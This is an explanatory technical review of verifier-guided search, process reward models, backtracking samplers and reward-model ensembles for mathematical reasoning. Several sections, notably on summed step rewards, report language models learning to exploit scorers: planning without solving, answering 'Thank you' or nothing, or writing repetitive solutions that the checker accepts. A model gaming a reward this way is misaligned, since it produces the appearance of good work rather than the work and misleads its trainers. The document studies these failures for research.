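In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which a language model writes many independent solutions. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, fine-tuned on GSM8K or MATH. The scorers were an outcome-supervised value model and a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels.

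The search kept b partial solutions and generated 8b candidates at each step, so it ended with b finished solutions. Yu and colleagues compared it with repeated sampling of b solutions, for b up to 32. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

Guided search started well ahead of repeated sampling but fell behind as the number of finished solutions grew. On GSM8K, search with the process reward model led by more than 20 points with one solution, but repeated sampling had overtaken it by 16 solutions and was about 5 points ahead at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the outcome-supervised model at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

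The losses were larger on harder problems. This table shows the lead of guided search over repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath on MATH, in percentage points of coverage:

| Problem difficulty | Outcome-supervised, 1 solution | Outcome-supervised, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
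| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The process reward model may have done worse partly because of its data. Yu and colleagues noticed that Math-Shepherd's labels were noisy and some were missing.

The comparison favours guided search in one respect, because the search generates roughly as much text to produce b finished solutions as repeated sampling does to produce 8b. If both generated the same amount of text, repeated sampling would overtake guided search sooner and might lead from the start. But measuring coverage favours repeated sampling, because beam search often returns solutions with the same opening, which tend to fail together. Coverage is also useful only if something can recognise the correct solution at the end. An exact check can do this for formal proofs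 and for code with good tests, but a chatbot has to choose one answer without such a check. The results don't show that guided search gives worse single answers.

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined every selection in a search that used the outcome-supervised model to keep 8 of 64 candidates. They completed each candidate several times, 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and called it valid if any completion reached the correct answer. They counted a generation failure if no candidate was valid at some step, and a selection failure if some were valid but the scorer kept none of them. Selection failures made up 77% to 89% of failures, depending on the model and the problems.

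These figures probably overstate the scorer's errors. Suppose a problem is so hard that each completion succeeds only 0.5% of the time, and all 64 candidates are equally good. With 16 completions each, about five candidates will succeed at least once by luck and count as valid. Any choice of 8 candidates would then have about a 52% chance of counting as a selection failure, although no better choice existed.

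Two other results support the main conclusion. Yu and colleagues increased the pool at the first selection to as many as 256 candidates. The share of problems with a valid candidate rose, but how often the scorers kept one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. They also tried scoring each partial solution by having the same outcome-supervised model score one random completion of it. This raised selection accuracy by 1.7 points on MATH and by 6.0 points on level 4 problems that the models hadn't trained on. Accuracy rose even though a single random completion adds a lot of noise, so the scorer must have been considerably more accurate on finished solutions than on partial ones.

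### Beam search can fail with exact values

Keeping only the top candidates can lose the best output even when the scores contain no error. In the binary-string example by Rohatgi and colleagues, a search guided by exact average rewards drops every prefix that begins with 0, although the best outputs begin that way. Halfway through a string of H digits, 2^(H/2 − 1) prefixes begin with 1, and all of them outrank every prefix that begins with 0. To retain any prefix that begins with 0, the search must keep more than 512 prefixes for 20 digits, more than 524,288 for 40 and more than about 560 trillion for 100.

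Using the exact weight W instead of the average reward doesn't always solve the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues give a second example, in which every string that begins with 1 has a reward of ½. A string that begins with 0 has a reward of 1 if its second half is all zeros, and 0 otherwise. For 20 digits, they set β to about 0.08, which makes the exact W 512 for the prefix 1 and 257 for the prefix 0. Beam search with up to 512 beams again ends up with only prefixes that begin with 1, so its reward is ½. A sampler that chooses each digit in proportion to the exact W begins with 0 a third of the time, nearly always completes those strings correctly, and gets an average reward of ⅔.

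Halving β would fix this example, because the prefix 0 would then have 256 times the weight of the prefix 1. But nearly all of that weight would come from one completion in 1,024, so an estimate from a few rollouts would usually miss that completion. Random resampling instead of pruning would at least sometimes keep the prefix with the lower score.

### Would a stronger evaluator solve the problem?

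In Dalal and colleagues' formula, the number of useful candidates grows exponentially with (Δ/σ)², so halving the noise σ can raise the limit from 8 candidates to almost 3,000. A better evaluator should therefore allow a much wider search, though still a limited one. Real errors may also shrink unevenly, so an evaluator that has improved on average may still have a few blind spots that a wide search will find.

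Step-level benchmarks give some idea of how often evaluators fail. In ProcessBench, an evaluator must find the first mistake in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on faulty and on correct solutions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model that reached an average F1 of 57.5, compared with 56.5 for the best process reward model in the 2024 ProcessBench paper. Both figures are for process reward models only and are too old to show how good the best evaluators of late 2026 are.

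An F1 score also doesn't distinguish soundness from completeness. An evaluator that accepted 57.5% of correct solutions and found the first mistake in 57.5% of faulty ones would score 57.5. An evaluator with rates of 95% and 41%, in either order, would score about the same. The difference matters for search, and developers need both rates to see it.

How well an evaluator works also depends on the problems it scores. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) compared the scores that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave to correct and incorrect solutions. The scores separated the two groups reasonably well on MATH-500, less well on OlympiadBench, and worst on DAPO-MATH-17k, where many correct solutions received low scores. If developers use each stronger evaluator on harder problems, scoring errors may stay about as common.

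There is little direct evidence. Dalal and colleagues found that a process reward model supports wider search than perplexity does, but they tested only one such model and search widths only up to 4. Yu and colleagues did not vary the size of their evaluators or the amount of training data. Stronger evaluators probably delay the point at which more search stops helping, but neither paper shows that they remove it.

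### Adding up step rewards in reinforcement learning

Because reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, an error that only one output in a thousand exploits can become the model's normal behaviour.

The usual training method values each step by the sum of its own reward and all later rewards, sometimes with a discount for later ones. With learned step rewards, this rewards the model for writing more steps. A solution with three steps that score 0.9 each gets a total of 2.7. If the model adds seven restatements that also score 0.9, the total rises to 9.0. Extra steps can even offset a mistake, since one restatement adds 0.9 and a wrong step that scores −0.7 subtracts less than that.

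Cheng and colleagues give an example from actual training, a nine-step solution whose first three steps only plan the work. The last column shows their alternative, which values each step by the lowest reward still to come and gives zero value to any step after the one with the lowest reward.

| Step | Learned reward | Sum of this and later rewards | Value under the weakest-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
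| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Under the sum, training makes the three planning steps more likely and all the others less likely. The easiest way to increase the reward is to plan and never solve the problem. Under the weakest-step rule, planning doesn't raise the reward when a bad step follows, and neither does repeating good steps.

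In practice, Cheng and colleagues used a smoother version of the rule. They multiplied each reward r by exp(−r/T), divided by the sum of exp(−r/T) over all steps, and added the results as usual. With a small T (they used 0.1), almost all the weight falls on the lowest reward.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 8,000 problems. With summed rewards, training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to around 30%. With the weakest-step rule, the best saved version reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% from training on final answers alone. Training with this rule also needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

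The weakest-step rule delayed the exploitation of errors but did not stop it. After about 270 updates, the learned reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and something similar happened in every run that used only step rewards. The model being trained had begun to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model scoring each step using only the text so far. The score can't reflect whether anything follows, so a harmless remark gets a good score even when it is the whole answer.

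Taking the minimum also tends to select a step whose score is too low. If ten steps are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the lowest score is on average 1.54σ too low. For 20 steps it is 1.87σ too low. The rule therefore penalises long solutions even when every step is correct. This bias would also favour the very short answers that Cheng and colleagues observed, though they don't discuss it and give other reasons for those answers.

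Adding correct final answers for a tenth of the problems made training more stable and raised the best average to 53.3%. Most of the increase came from AMC23, a set of only 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four benchmarks rose from 45.4% to 46.0%. Two other base models gained 2 and 3 points.

Even this mixture failed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards in a run with Qwen2.5-7B. The model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, the process reward model had never learned to penalise repetition, and training collapsed within five updates.

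### Using step scores only where outcomes give no signal

VeriGate uses step rewards only when final answers can't guide training. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method in which the language model writes several solutions to each problem. A program checks the final answers and gives each solution a reward of 1 or 0, and training then makes the solutions with above-average rewards more likely. If every solution in the group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. With 8 solutions and a 5% success rate, this happens 66% of the time. On MATH, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got no reward on 46% of problems before training and on 40% after one pass through the data.

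VeriGate treats three cases differently:

- Some solutions are right and some wrong: training uses only the final answers, as in ordinary GRPO.
- All solutions are right: training adds no step rewards, since the model can already solve the problem.
- All solutions are wrong: each step gets the sum of its own and all later step scores. VeriGate subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation.

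Agrawal and colleagues trained the model on mathematics and tested it on six benchmarks. Averaging their six results for each method gives:

| Training of the 1.5B model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Final answers only (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6% |
| Product of the step scores, on every problem | 10.0% |
| Product of the step scores, only when all solutions are wrong | 26.7% |
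| VeriGate's step rewards, on every problem | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Restricting where the step scores act made the largest difference. It added almost 17 points to the cruder method, which multiplies the step scores into one reward, and brought it within about a point of VeriGate.

Agrawal and colleagues report improvements over GRPO of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These figures match the average relative gains on the six benchmarks. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. Relative gains exaggerate small changes on hard tests. For example, the larger model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, rose from 6.67% to 10%, a 50% relative improvement from one more correct answer.

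The claim that VeriGate resists exploitation needs qualification, because training can still favour longer solutions on problems where every solution failed. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every summed reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves training unchanged. But a reward model that overrates every step by the same amount raises the sums of early steps more, because those sums include more later steps. Suppose one wrong solution has three steps, another has six, and every step scores 0.5. After VeriGate's adjustment, the first step of the shorter solution gets 0 and the first step of the longer one gets 1.8, while the last step of each gets −1.2. Training therefore favours the longer solution and discourages finishing, even though every step had the same score. Cheng and colleagues describe this weakness of summed rewards.

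A further comparison also scored outputs with Math-Shepherd's reward model, which was not used in training. The method that multiplies step scores got 0.51 from the reward model used in training but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's. VeriGate got 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Agrawal and colleagues take this as evidence that VeriGate reasons better, but its outputs were not correct more often. The two methods' rewards for correct final answers were nearly identical, at 0.016 for VeriGate and 0.017 for the other method.

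Agrawal and colleagues state that VeriGate still depends on the quality of the process reward model, whose biases can affect training whenever all solutions are wrong. They also note that poor division of the text into steps can misdirect the rewards, and that they tested the method only on mathematics. The first limit is especially important because VeriGate uses step scores only on the model's hardest problems, and in the paper's comparison those scores were least reliable on the hardest datasets. Step scores can still help on such problems. When Agrawal and colleagues trained the 1.5B model only on MATH problems that it had failed completely, it scored 35.0% on MATH-500 with VeriGate, 36.4% with the product of step scores, and 20.0% with final answers alone.

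## Can a better decoding procedure contain one evaluator's errors?

Beam search can't recover a prefix it has dropped, and a token-by-token sampler can't remove a token it has written, so neither can undo a mistake caused by a wrong score. Rohatgi and colleagues propose value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking (VGB), which sometimes erases the last token instead of adding another. When the rewards of finished outputs are exact, wrong scores for unfinished ones can slow VGB down, but they don't change the distribution it eventually samples from.

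### A random walk on the tree of prefixes

The possible prefixes form a tree. The root is the empty output, each prefix branches into its one-token extensions, and the finished outputs are the leaves. Token-by-token sampling only moves away from the root, while VGB moves in both directions. Each step works as follows:

1. With probability ½, the program leaves the text as it is.
2. Otherwise it gives a weight of V(prefix) to erasing the last token, and a weight of p(t | prefix) · V(prefix + t) to adding token t.
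3. It picks one of these moves with a probability proportional to its weight.

As before, p is the base model's probability and V the learned score. An empty output can only grow, and a finished one can only shrink. (Without the pauses in the first step, the walk would alternate forever between even and odd lengths.)

The weights for adding tokens are the same as in token-by-token sampling. They add up to N(prefix), the base model's average of the scores one token later, so the odds of erasing rather than adding are V(prefix)/N(prefix). If the scores are exact, the program is equally likely to erase or add. If the continuations score worse on average than the prefix did, it is more likely to erase than to add. VGB can therefore use scores that arrive one step late. In the earlier example with binary digits, the late score doesn't help the program choose a digit, but the program then erases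 a 0 65% of the time and a 1 41% of the time.

If the outputs in the three-letter example are shortened to two letters, the walk is small enough to follow by hand. An output still earns 1 only if it contains no c, so the prefixes a and b each have an exact value of 2/3. Suppose the learned score for a is 4/3, twice its exact value, and all other scores are exact.

| Current text | Erase | Add a | Add b | Stay |
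|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | – | 33.3% | 16.7% | 50% |
| a | 33.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 50% |
| b | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| aa, ab, ba or bb | 50% | – | – | 50% |

A walk might go from the empty text to *a*, stay there for one step, return to the empty text, and then move to *b* and *ba*. VGB moves from the empty text to *a* twice as often as to *b*, but it also erases *a* more often. In the long run, it spends 5% of its steps at each of the four allowed outputs, so half of the finished outputs it visits begin with *a*, as they should. Token-by-token sampling would begin 67% of its outputs with *a*.

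The errors cancel in outputs of any length, for the following reason:

1. Give each link in the tree a weight, equal to the base model's probability of the longer prefix times that prefix's score. VGB always picks among the links at its current position in proportion to these weights.
2. A walk of this kind settles into a balance in which it crosses every link equally often in both directions. The time it spends at a prefix is then proportional to the total weight of the links there.
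3. A finished output y has only one link. With exact final rewards, its weight is p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), which is also the numerator of the target distribution.

The scores of unfinished prefixes don't appear in the last line, so they can't affect how much time the walk spends at one finished output compared with another. The idea comes from a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989, which used approximate counts of a problem's solutions to draw solutions at random.

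The argument requires the scores to be positive wherever a good output lies ahead, since a score of zero cuts off everything beyond that prefix, but it doesn't require them to be accurate. They do need to be reasonably good for the walk to finish in a practical amount of time. If every unfinished prefix in the 100-letter task had a score of 1, the walk would spend only about one step in 10²⁰ at a finished output.

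### The guarantee and its price

Suppose that every score of an unfinished prefix is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth and that the final rewards are exact. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB can then bring its finished outputs as close to the target distribution as desired in about H² · (1 + ε)⁴ steps, times logarithmic terms. Cutting the remaining distance by a factor of ten adds steps but doesn't multiply their number. In token-by-token sampling, the distance depends on the scores, and extra computation doesn't reduce it.

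The H² arises because the walk is equally likely to add or erase a token. Such a walk needs an average of H² moves to first get H tokens from its starting point. A run can also end at an unfinished prefix, and the program must then start again. With exact scores, the walk spends only 1/(2H) of its time at finished outputs, so it takes about H runs to get one, or H³ steps in total. For 100 decisions, that is 10,000 steps per run and a million altogether, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 100 steps for token-by-token sampling. Making the walk pause longer at finished outputs would reduce the total to about H², which may be the limit for algorithms of this type.

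In the experiments, the program stops at the first finished output. This saves a lot of time but loses the guarantee. In the two-letter example, 57% of the outputs would then begin with a, which is better than 67% but still not half. The authors acknowledge that stopping early can bias the output.

If the final rewards are also learned, the walk converges to the base model's distribution reweighted by the learned final scores, including their errors. If those scores are within 10% of their true values, every finished output's probability is within a factor of 1.21 of its target, regardless of length. Errors in the scores of unfinished prefixes still cancel.

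A second theorem assumes only the condition on average error given earlier, and it also allows learned final rewards. VGB then takes on the order of H⁵ steps, and the guarantee is much weaker. For all but a fraction δ of the target's probability, each output's probability under the target is at most 48H(1 + ε)²/δ times its probability under VGB.

With δ = 0.1 and ε = 1, that factor is 192,000 for 100 letters and 576,000 for 300. Token-by-token sampling with scores that overrate the letter a by a factor of two would make a balanced output about 360 times rarer at 100 letters and 47 million times rarer at 300. VGB's guaranteed factor grows in proportion to H, while the factor for token-by-token sampling grows exponentially, so the guarantee is better than the simple method's actual performance only when outputs are long or errors are large. VGB may do much better than its guarantee, however.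 If the program can evaluate the rewards of finished outputs, it can run VGB a number of times proportional to H and keep the output with the highest reward. The expected reward of that output is nearly the target distribution's average or higher.

### Experiments on short outputs

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB mainly on tasks small enough to check its distribution. In the three-letter task, where VGB came closer to the target than the other backtracking sampler, outputs had 5 to 10 letters, so there were at most 1,024 allowed outputs. The scoring networks learned from 500, 1,000 or 10,000 rollouts. With plenty of training data, VGB's step count grew roughly with H², as the theory predicts, but with little data it grew considerably faster.

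The parity task is the one in which mistakes become visible late. An output consists of 8 to 10 blocks of four or five binary digits. The base model writes all but the last digit of each block at random. The last digit is a check digit, which is 1 if the digits before it contain an odd number of 1s, and the output earns a reward only if every check digit is 0. If the scoring network can detect a bad check digit once it is written but not predict it, a token-by-token sampler gets each block right half the time, so it completes ten blocks correctly about once in 1,024 attempts. VGB can erase the last two digits of a bad block and try again. Its lead over token-by-token sampling, which held even in clock time, came mainly at the stage of training when the network could detect bad check digits but not predict them.

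A third task uses a small transformer trained from scratch on strings of 32 brackets. The string must be balanced, so that every opening bracket has a matching closing one. In the training data, 80% of the brackets were square and 20% round. The test began with 16 round brackets, an unusual opening that the base model completed correctly only 2.8% of the time. A network trained on 10,000 completions provided the scores, including those for finished strings. Each method then wrote 3,000 completions:

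| Method | Correct | Different correct completions | Steps per completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token sampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 32 candidates for each token | 92.6% | 1 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Always keeping the best of 32 tokens produced only one distinct correct string. VGB was about as accurate and produced 137. It took 393 steps per completion, whereas with exact scores it would have needed an average of 17², or 289. The version with momentum is five times faster because it tends to keep moving in the same direction. These step counts leave out some of the computation, because VGB scored all eight possible next tokens at every step.

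The bracket task also shows that backtracking can help well before the output is complete. In one set of token-by-token completions, the first mistake most often came at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth of 17 tokens. The average score then dropped within a few tokens, so a program could have detected the mistake early.

A further comparison on 12 unusual openings used exact final rewards for every method and measured how well each one reproduced the positions of the opening brackets. VGB had a lower error than token-by-token sampling on all 12, averaging 0.25 compared with 0.39, but the version with momentum lost this advantage. Drawing complete strings from the base model until one is correct gives exactly the right distribution. This took an average of 604 steps compared with VGB's 416, and was faster than VGB on two of the openings, so VGB saved only about a third of the steps on these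 short outputs.

The most realistic task used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, to write one-line test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. Outputs had 32 tokens, and final rewards were exact. The table compares 1,000 valid test cases per run with the target distribution, with standard errors in brackets:

| Measure | VGB | Token-by-token sampling |
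|---|---|---|
| Error in the histogram of list lengths | 69.75 (7.98) | 92.20 (6.64) |
| Error in the share of object types | 0.0172 (0.0018) | 0.0137 (0.0031) |
| Share of distinct test cases | 0.3741 (0.0033) | 0.3700 (0.0036) |

Only the difference in the first row is larger than the noise, at about 2.2 standard errors. The paper suggests that some list lengths are much harder to generate correctly than others, which would bias a sampler that can't go back. VGB's advantage also depended on the scoring network's input. VGB produced valid test cases more often than token-by-token sampling when the input was an average over all the tokens written so far, but not when it contained information from the last token only. This may be because a score based only on the last token contains little information about earlier mistakes.

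VGB can also help without a trained score. In the last task, the same language model had to write 32 tokens without the letter e, which it managed in 6 of 10,000 unguided attempts. The usual method blocks any token containing an e. The model can then start a word that it can't finish correctly, and one sentence contained "two hamburgars". VGB used the rule as the score, lowered by a constant factor for each token still to be written. Over a broad range of values for that factor, GPT-4o-mini preferred VGB's sentences for coherence.

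The outputs in these experiments were all much shorter than a long chain of reasoning. The longest were 50 binary digits, and no language model wrote more than 32 tokens. A 1,000-token answer would take about a million moves at one token per move. With blocks of 50 tokens, H falls to 20, and a walk with exact scores would reach a finished answer after 400 moves on average. The program would write about 210 blocks on the way, or 10,500 tokens, not counting candidates it generates and rejects.

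*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (Jeon and Tao, 2026) extends VGB to images and robot paths. A diffusion model creates an image by removing noise in stages, so the program goes back by adding noise. Jeon and Tao prove that the final distribution is correct even if the scores for the noisy stages are wrong, as long as the final reward is exact and the steps that add and remove noise match properly. Scoring errors can still slow the walk. In a two-dimensional test with badly distorted scores, the distance from the target was 2.78 after 512 returns to a finished sample and 1.07 after 32,768, close to the 1.00 obtained with exact scores. For practical tasks, they use a search based on the same idea but without the guarantee. When planning paths for several robots, this search succeeded 84.8% of the time at the largest budget, compared with 71.2% for the best alternative. At small budgets,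 it did worse than two of the alternatives.

### Resampling a population of partial outputs

VGB repairs a bad decision after making it. Sequential Monte Carlo instead keeps many partial outputs, so that one wrong score is less likely to eliminate every good one. The program starts N outputs and repeats three operations:

1. The base model extends each partial output by one token or block.
2. Each extended output gets a weight equal to its new score divided by its old one.
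3. The program draws N outputs from this population, with replacement, in proportion to the weights.

If four partial outputs have weights of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the next population contains on average two copies of the first, one each of the second and third, and none of the last. A prefix with a lower score often survives, unlike in beam search. In the binary-string example, beam search drops every prefix that begins with 0. Those prefixes score half as much as the others, so about a third of the resampled population would begin with 0. But if the last copy of a good prefix disappears, the program can't bring it back.

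Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a bound for this method when the final rewards are exact:

distance from the target ≤ √( H² · C · (D + 1) / N )

C is the largest factor by which the target distribution raises the base model's probability of any next token. D measures how far the learned scores distort the distribution over prefixes, and is an upper bound on the chi-squared divergence at every length. D is a kind of average, so a few badly wrong scores needn't ruin the guarantee.

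In the letter example with scores that overrate the letter a by 10%, C is 1.5 and D is only 0.002. Even so, the bound requires about 1.5 million partial outputs to guarantee a distance of 0.1 for 100 letters, although token-by-token sampling already achieves 0.19. The bound is more useful for comparing how computation grows with output length. N must grow with H², and each of the N outputs has H tokens, so the total work grows with H³, as in VGB. But a computer can extend all N outputs at the same time, so the waiting time grows with H, while VGB has to take its H² steps one after another.

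The two methods also differ in how quickly more computation reduces their error. Sequential Monte Carlo needs four times as many outputs to halve its error bound, whereas VGB's distance shrinks exponentially with extra steps. Golowich and colleagues also obtain exponential improvement for sequential Monte Carlo by adding a rule that sometimes rejects a whole run and restarts it, but their result requires every score to be within a constant factor of its true value.

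Even with perfect scores, sequential Monte Carlo is limited because the base model writes each extension without guidance and the scores affect only resampling. With N = 1, resampling has no alternatives to choose from, so the program samples exactly as the base model would. Golowich and colleagues show that N must grow at least as fast as √H in some cases where token-by-token sampling with a single output would be exact. Their modified algorithm uses each extension's score to accept or reject it before it enters the population. This algorithm matches the token-by-token method when scores are perfect and still satisfies the earlier bound when they aren't.

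Any method in this family that judges prefixes without looking ahead must keep several outputs. Golowich and colleagues prove that the number of outputs must grow at least as fast as log H / log log H, even if every score is within a constant factor of the truth. This bound grows very slowly, and it is unknown whether any algorithm achieves it.

They also tested whether the two quantities in the bound predict real errors. The base model and the target were the same language model with different prompts. When the scores were exact, the sampling error rose with a measure related to C. When the base model already matched the target and only the scores varied, the error rose with the scores' distortion.

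For most MATH500 problems, sequential Monte Carlo with 32 partial outputs found the correct answer more often than best-of-32 over 100 runs of each method. But process reward models with less distorted scores didn't lead to more correct answers, and larger distortion often went with higher accuracy. One possible reason is that distorted scores can exaggerate real differences in quality. In the earlier binary-digit task, squaring the exact weights raises the average reward from 0.73 to 0.88, although it moves the program away from the target distribution. A theory of accurate sampling may therefore be of limited relevance to someone who only wants the right answer.

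### Longer blocks, rollouts and extra samples

A program can also rely on unfinished scores less often. The bracket experiments varied the block length for two methods, one that keeps the best candidate block and one that samples among the candidates in proportion to their scores. Each cell gives the share of correct completions, followed by the number of different correct ones:

| Block length | Best of 4 | Best of 32 | Sampling among 32 |
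|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 86.8%, 79 | 92.6%, 1 | 54.6%, 129 |
| 2 tokens | 64.4%, 78 | 93.6%, 2 | 59.6%, 130 |
| 4 tokens | 40.7%, 103 | 92.4%, 25 | 64.5%, 140 |
| 8 tokens | 23.8%, 105 | 89.9%, 70 | 69.3%, 132 |
| 16 tokens | 11.3%, 73 | 58.4%, 130 | 58.0%, 137 |

Sampling improved with longer blocks up to 8 tokens, as one would expect if errors compound over fewer decisions. Keeping the best of 32 candidates gave much more variety with longer blocks and lost little accuracy up to 8 tokens. With only 4 candidates, every increase in block length reduced accuracy.

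In the last row, a block of 16 tokens is almost the whole completion, which the base model gets right 2.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success is 60% in 32 attempts and 11% in 4, almost exactly the accuracies in the table. So at this length the scorer picked a correct candidate nearly every time there was one, and accuracy was limited by how often the base model produced one. With longer blocks, accuracy depends less on the scorer and more on the base model, so they work best when the base model is fairly reliable or the program can generate many candidates. This is consistent with Xie and colleagues' dialogue experiments, where the base model was competent and longer blocks helped.

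Rollouts let a program look ahead by completing a prefix a few times and using the average result instead of a learned score for the prefix. Yu and colleagues found that even one random completion improved selection. Rollout errors are also less harmful because they don't push the outputs consistently in one direction. If the letters a and b are equally good choices, new rollouts favour each equally often, while a learned score that overrates a does so in every run.

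But rollouts fail when success is rare. At the start of a 100-letter output, the chance that any of eight rollouts avoids the letter c is about 3 in 10¹⁷, so all candidates would score zero. A network could learn from easier prefixes that c is always bad. Rollouts also use many tokens. For an answer of 20 blocks with 50 tokens each, trying four candidates per block with eight rollouts each would take about 304,000 tokens, enough for best-of-N to write 304 complete answers.

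Some of this cost is unnecessary if the program can tell which scores to distrust. Rohatgi and colleagues mention awareness of uncertainty as one proposed way to make search more robust. The simplest requirement is calibration, which means that among prefixes with a score of 0.7, the base model should finish 70% successfully. A calibrated score q indicates how many completions the program needs. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the number N must satisfy 1 − (1 − q)^N ≥ 0.95:

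| Success probability | Completions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 59 |

Suppose a program draws enough completions of a prefix to have a 95% chance of getting at least one correct. If an overconfident process reward model gives the prefix a score of 0.5 when the true probability is 0.1, the program draws five completions, and the chance is only 41%. If the model instead reports a range from 0.1 to 0.5, the program can use the lower end and draw 29. For a prefix with a reliable score of 0.9, it needs only two.

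This approach uses extra computation only where the model is uncertain, so a confident mistake gets as few samples as a confident correct judgement. Extra samples also give the evaluator more chances to choose an output it overrates, so they help most when a reliable check of the finished outputs determines the final choice.

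## Does averaging several reward models cancel their errors?

Developers can give the same job to a group of evaluators, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. Averaging reduces errors that differ between members but leaves errors that all members share.

Suppose K reward models score the same prefix. Each has an error with mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has the variance

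σ² · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/K )

For K models, the variance of the average error is the sum of K variances of σ² and K(K − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by K². With four models and ρ = 0.5, this variance is 0.625σ², so the typical error shrinks by only 21%. Four independent models would halve the typical error. As K grows, the variance approaches ρσ² but never falls below it.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, also express this as an effective number of evaluators, K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ). This is how many independent models would give an equally accurate average:

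| Models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

### How much longer could an output be?

The effective number also gives a rough idea of how much an ensemble could help with long outputs, though this calculation is an illustration, not a published result. In token-by-token sampling, the distance from the target distribution grows as ε√H. If the errors are small, each decision adds a KL divergence of about half the variance of the error in the log score. Averaging the log scores of several models divides that variance by the effective number, so the output can have that many times more decisions at the same distance from the target distribution.

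If one model keeps the distance below 0.1 for 100 decisions, averaging four models with independent errors could keep it there for 400. If the models' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, four models reach 160 decisions, and adding more models cannot raise this above 200. A single model could match that limit by scoring blocks twice as long.

The same limit affects searches that keep the highest-scoring candidate. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the winner among N candidates is overrated on average by at most √(2v log N), where v is the variance of the averaged error. With four models and ρ = 0.5, a search over 84 candidates has the same bound as a search over 16 with a single model. With unlimited models, a search over 256 candidates would have that bound.

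### Mean, minimum and penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine scores. The first is the mean. The second is the minimum, which protects against overrating as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the output. The third is the mean minus λ times the variance of the members' scores, which penalises disagreement. An invented example with four members and λ = 0.5 shows how they differ:

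| Candidate | True quality | Four scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged about right by all | 5.5 | 6, 5, 6, 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Overrated by one model | 4 | 12, 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Underrated by one model | 7 | 7, 7, 7, 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Overrated by all | 3 | 8, 8, 7, 8 | 7.8 | 7 | 7.7 |

The mean ranks the second candidate above the first because of a single extreme score. The other two rules avoid this mistake but give the best candidate low scores because one model underrates it. All three rules rank the worst candidate first because every model overrates it.

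The minimum also makes poor use of accurate members. If four members have independent, normally distributed errors with variance σ², the minimum has a variance of 0.49σ², about twice that of the mean. It is therefore worth using only if single models often overrate an output by a lot.

Another problem is that preference training doesn't determine the zero point of a model's scores, so it can differ between models. If one model's scores are all 5 points lower than the others', the minimum is usually that model's score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero. For prefixes, the zero point may also change with length.

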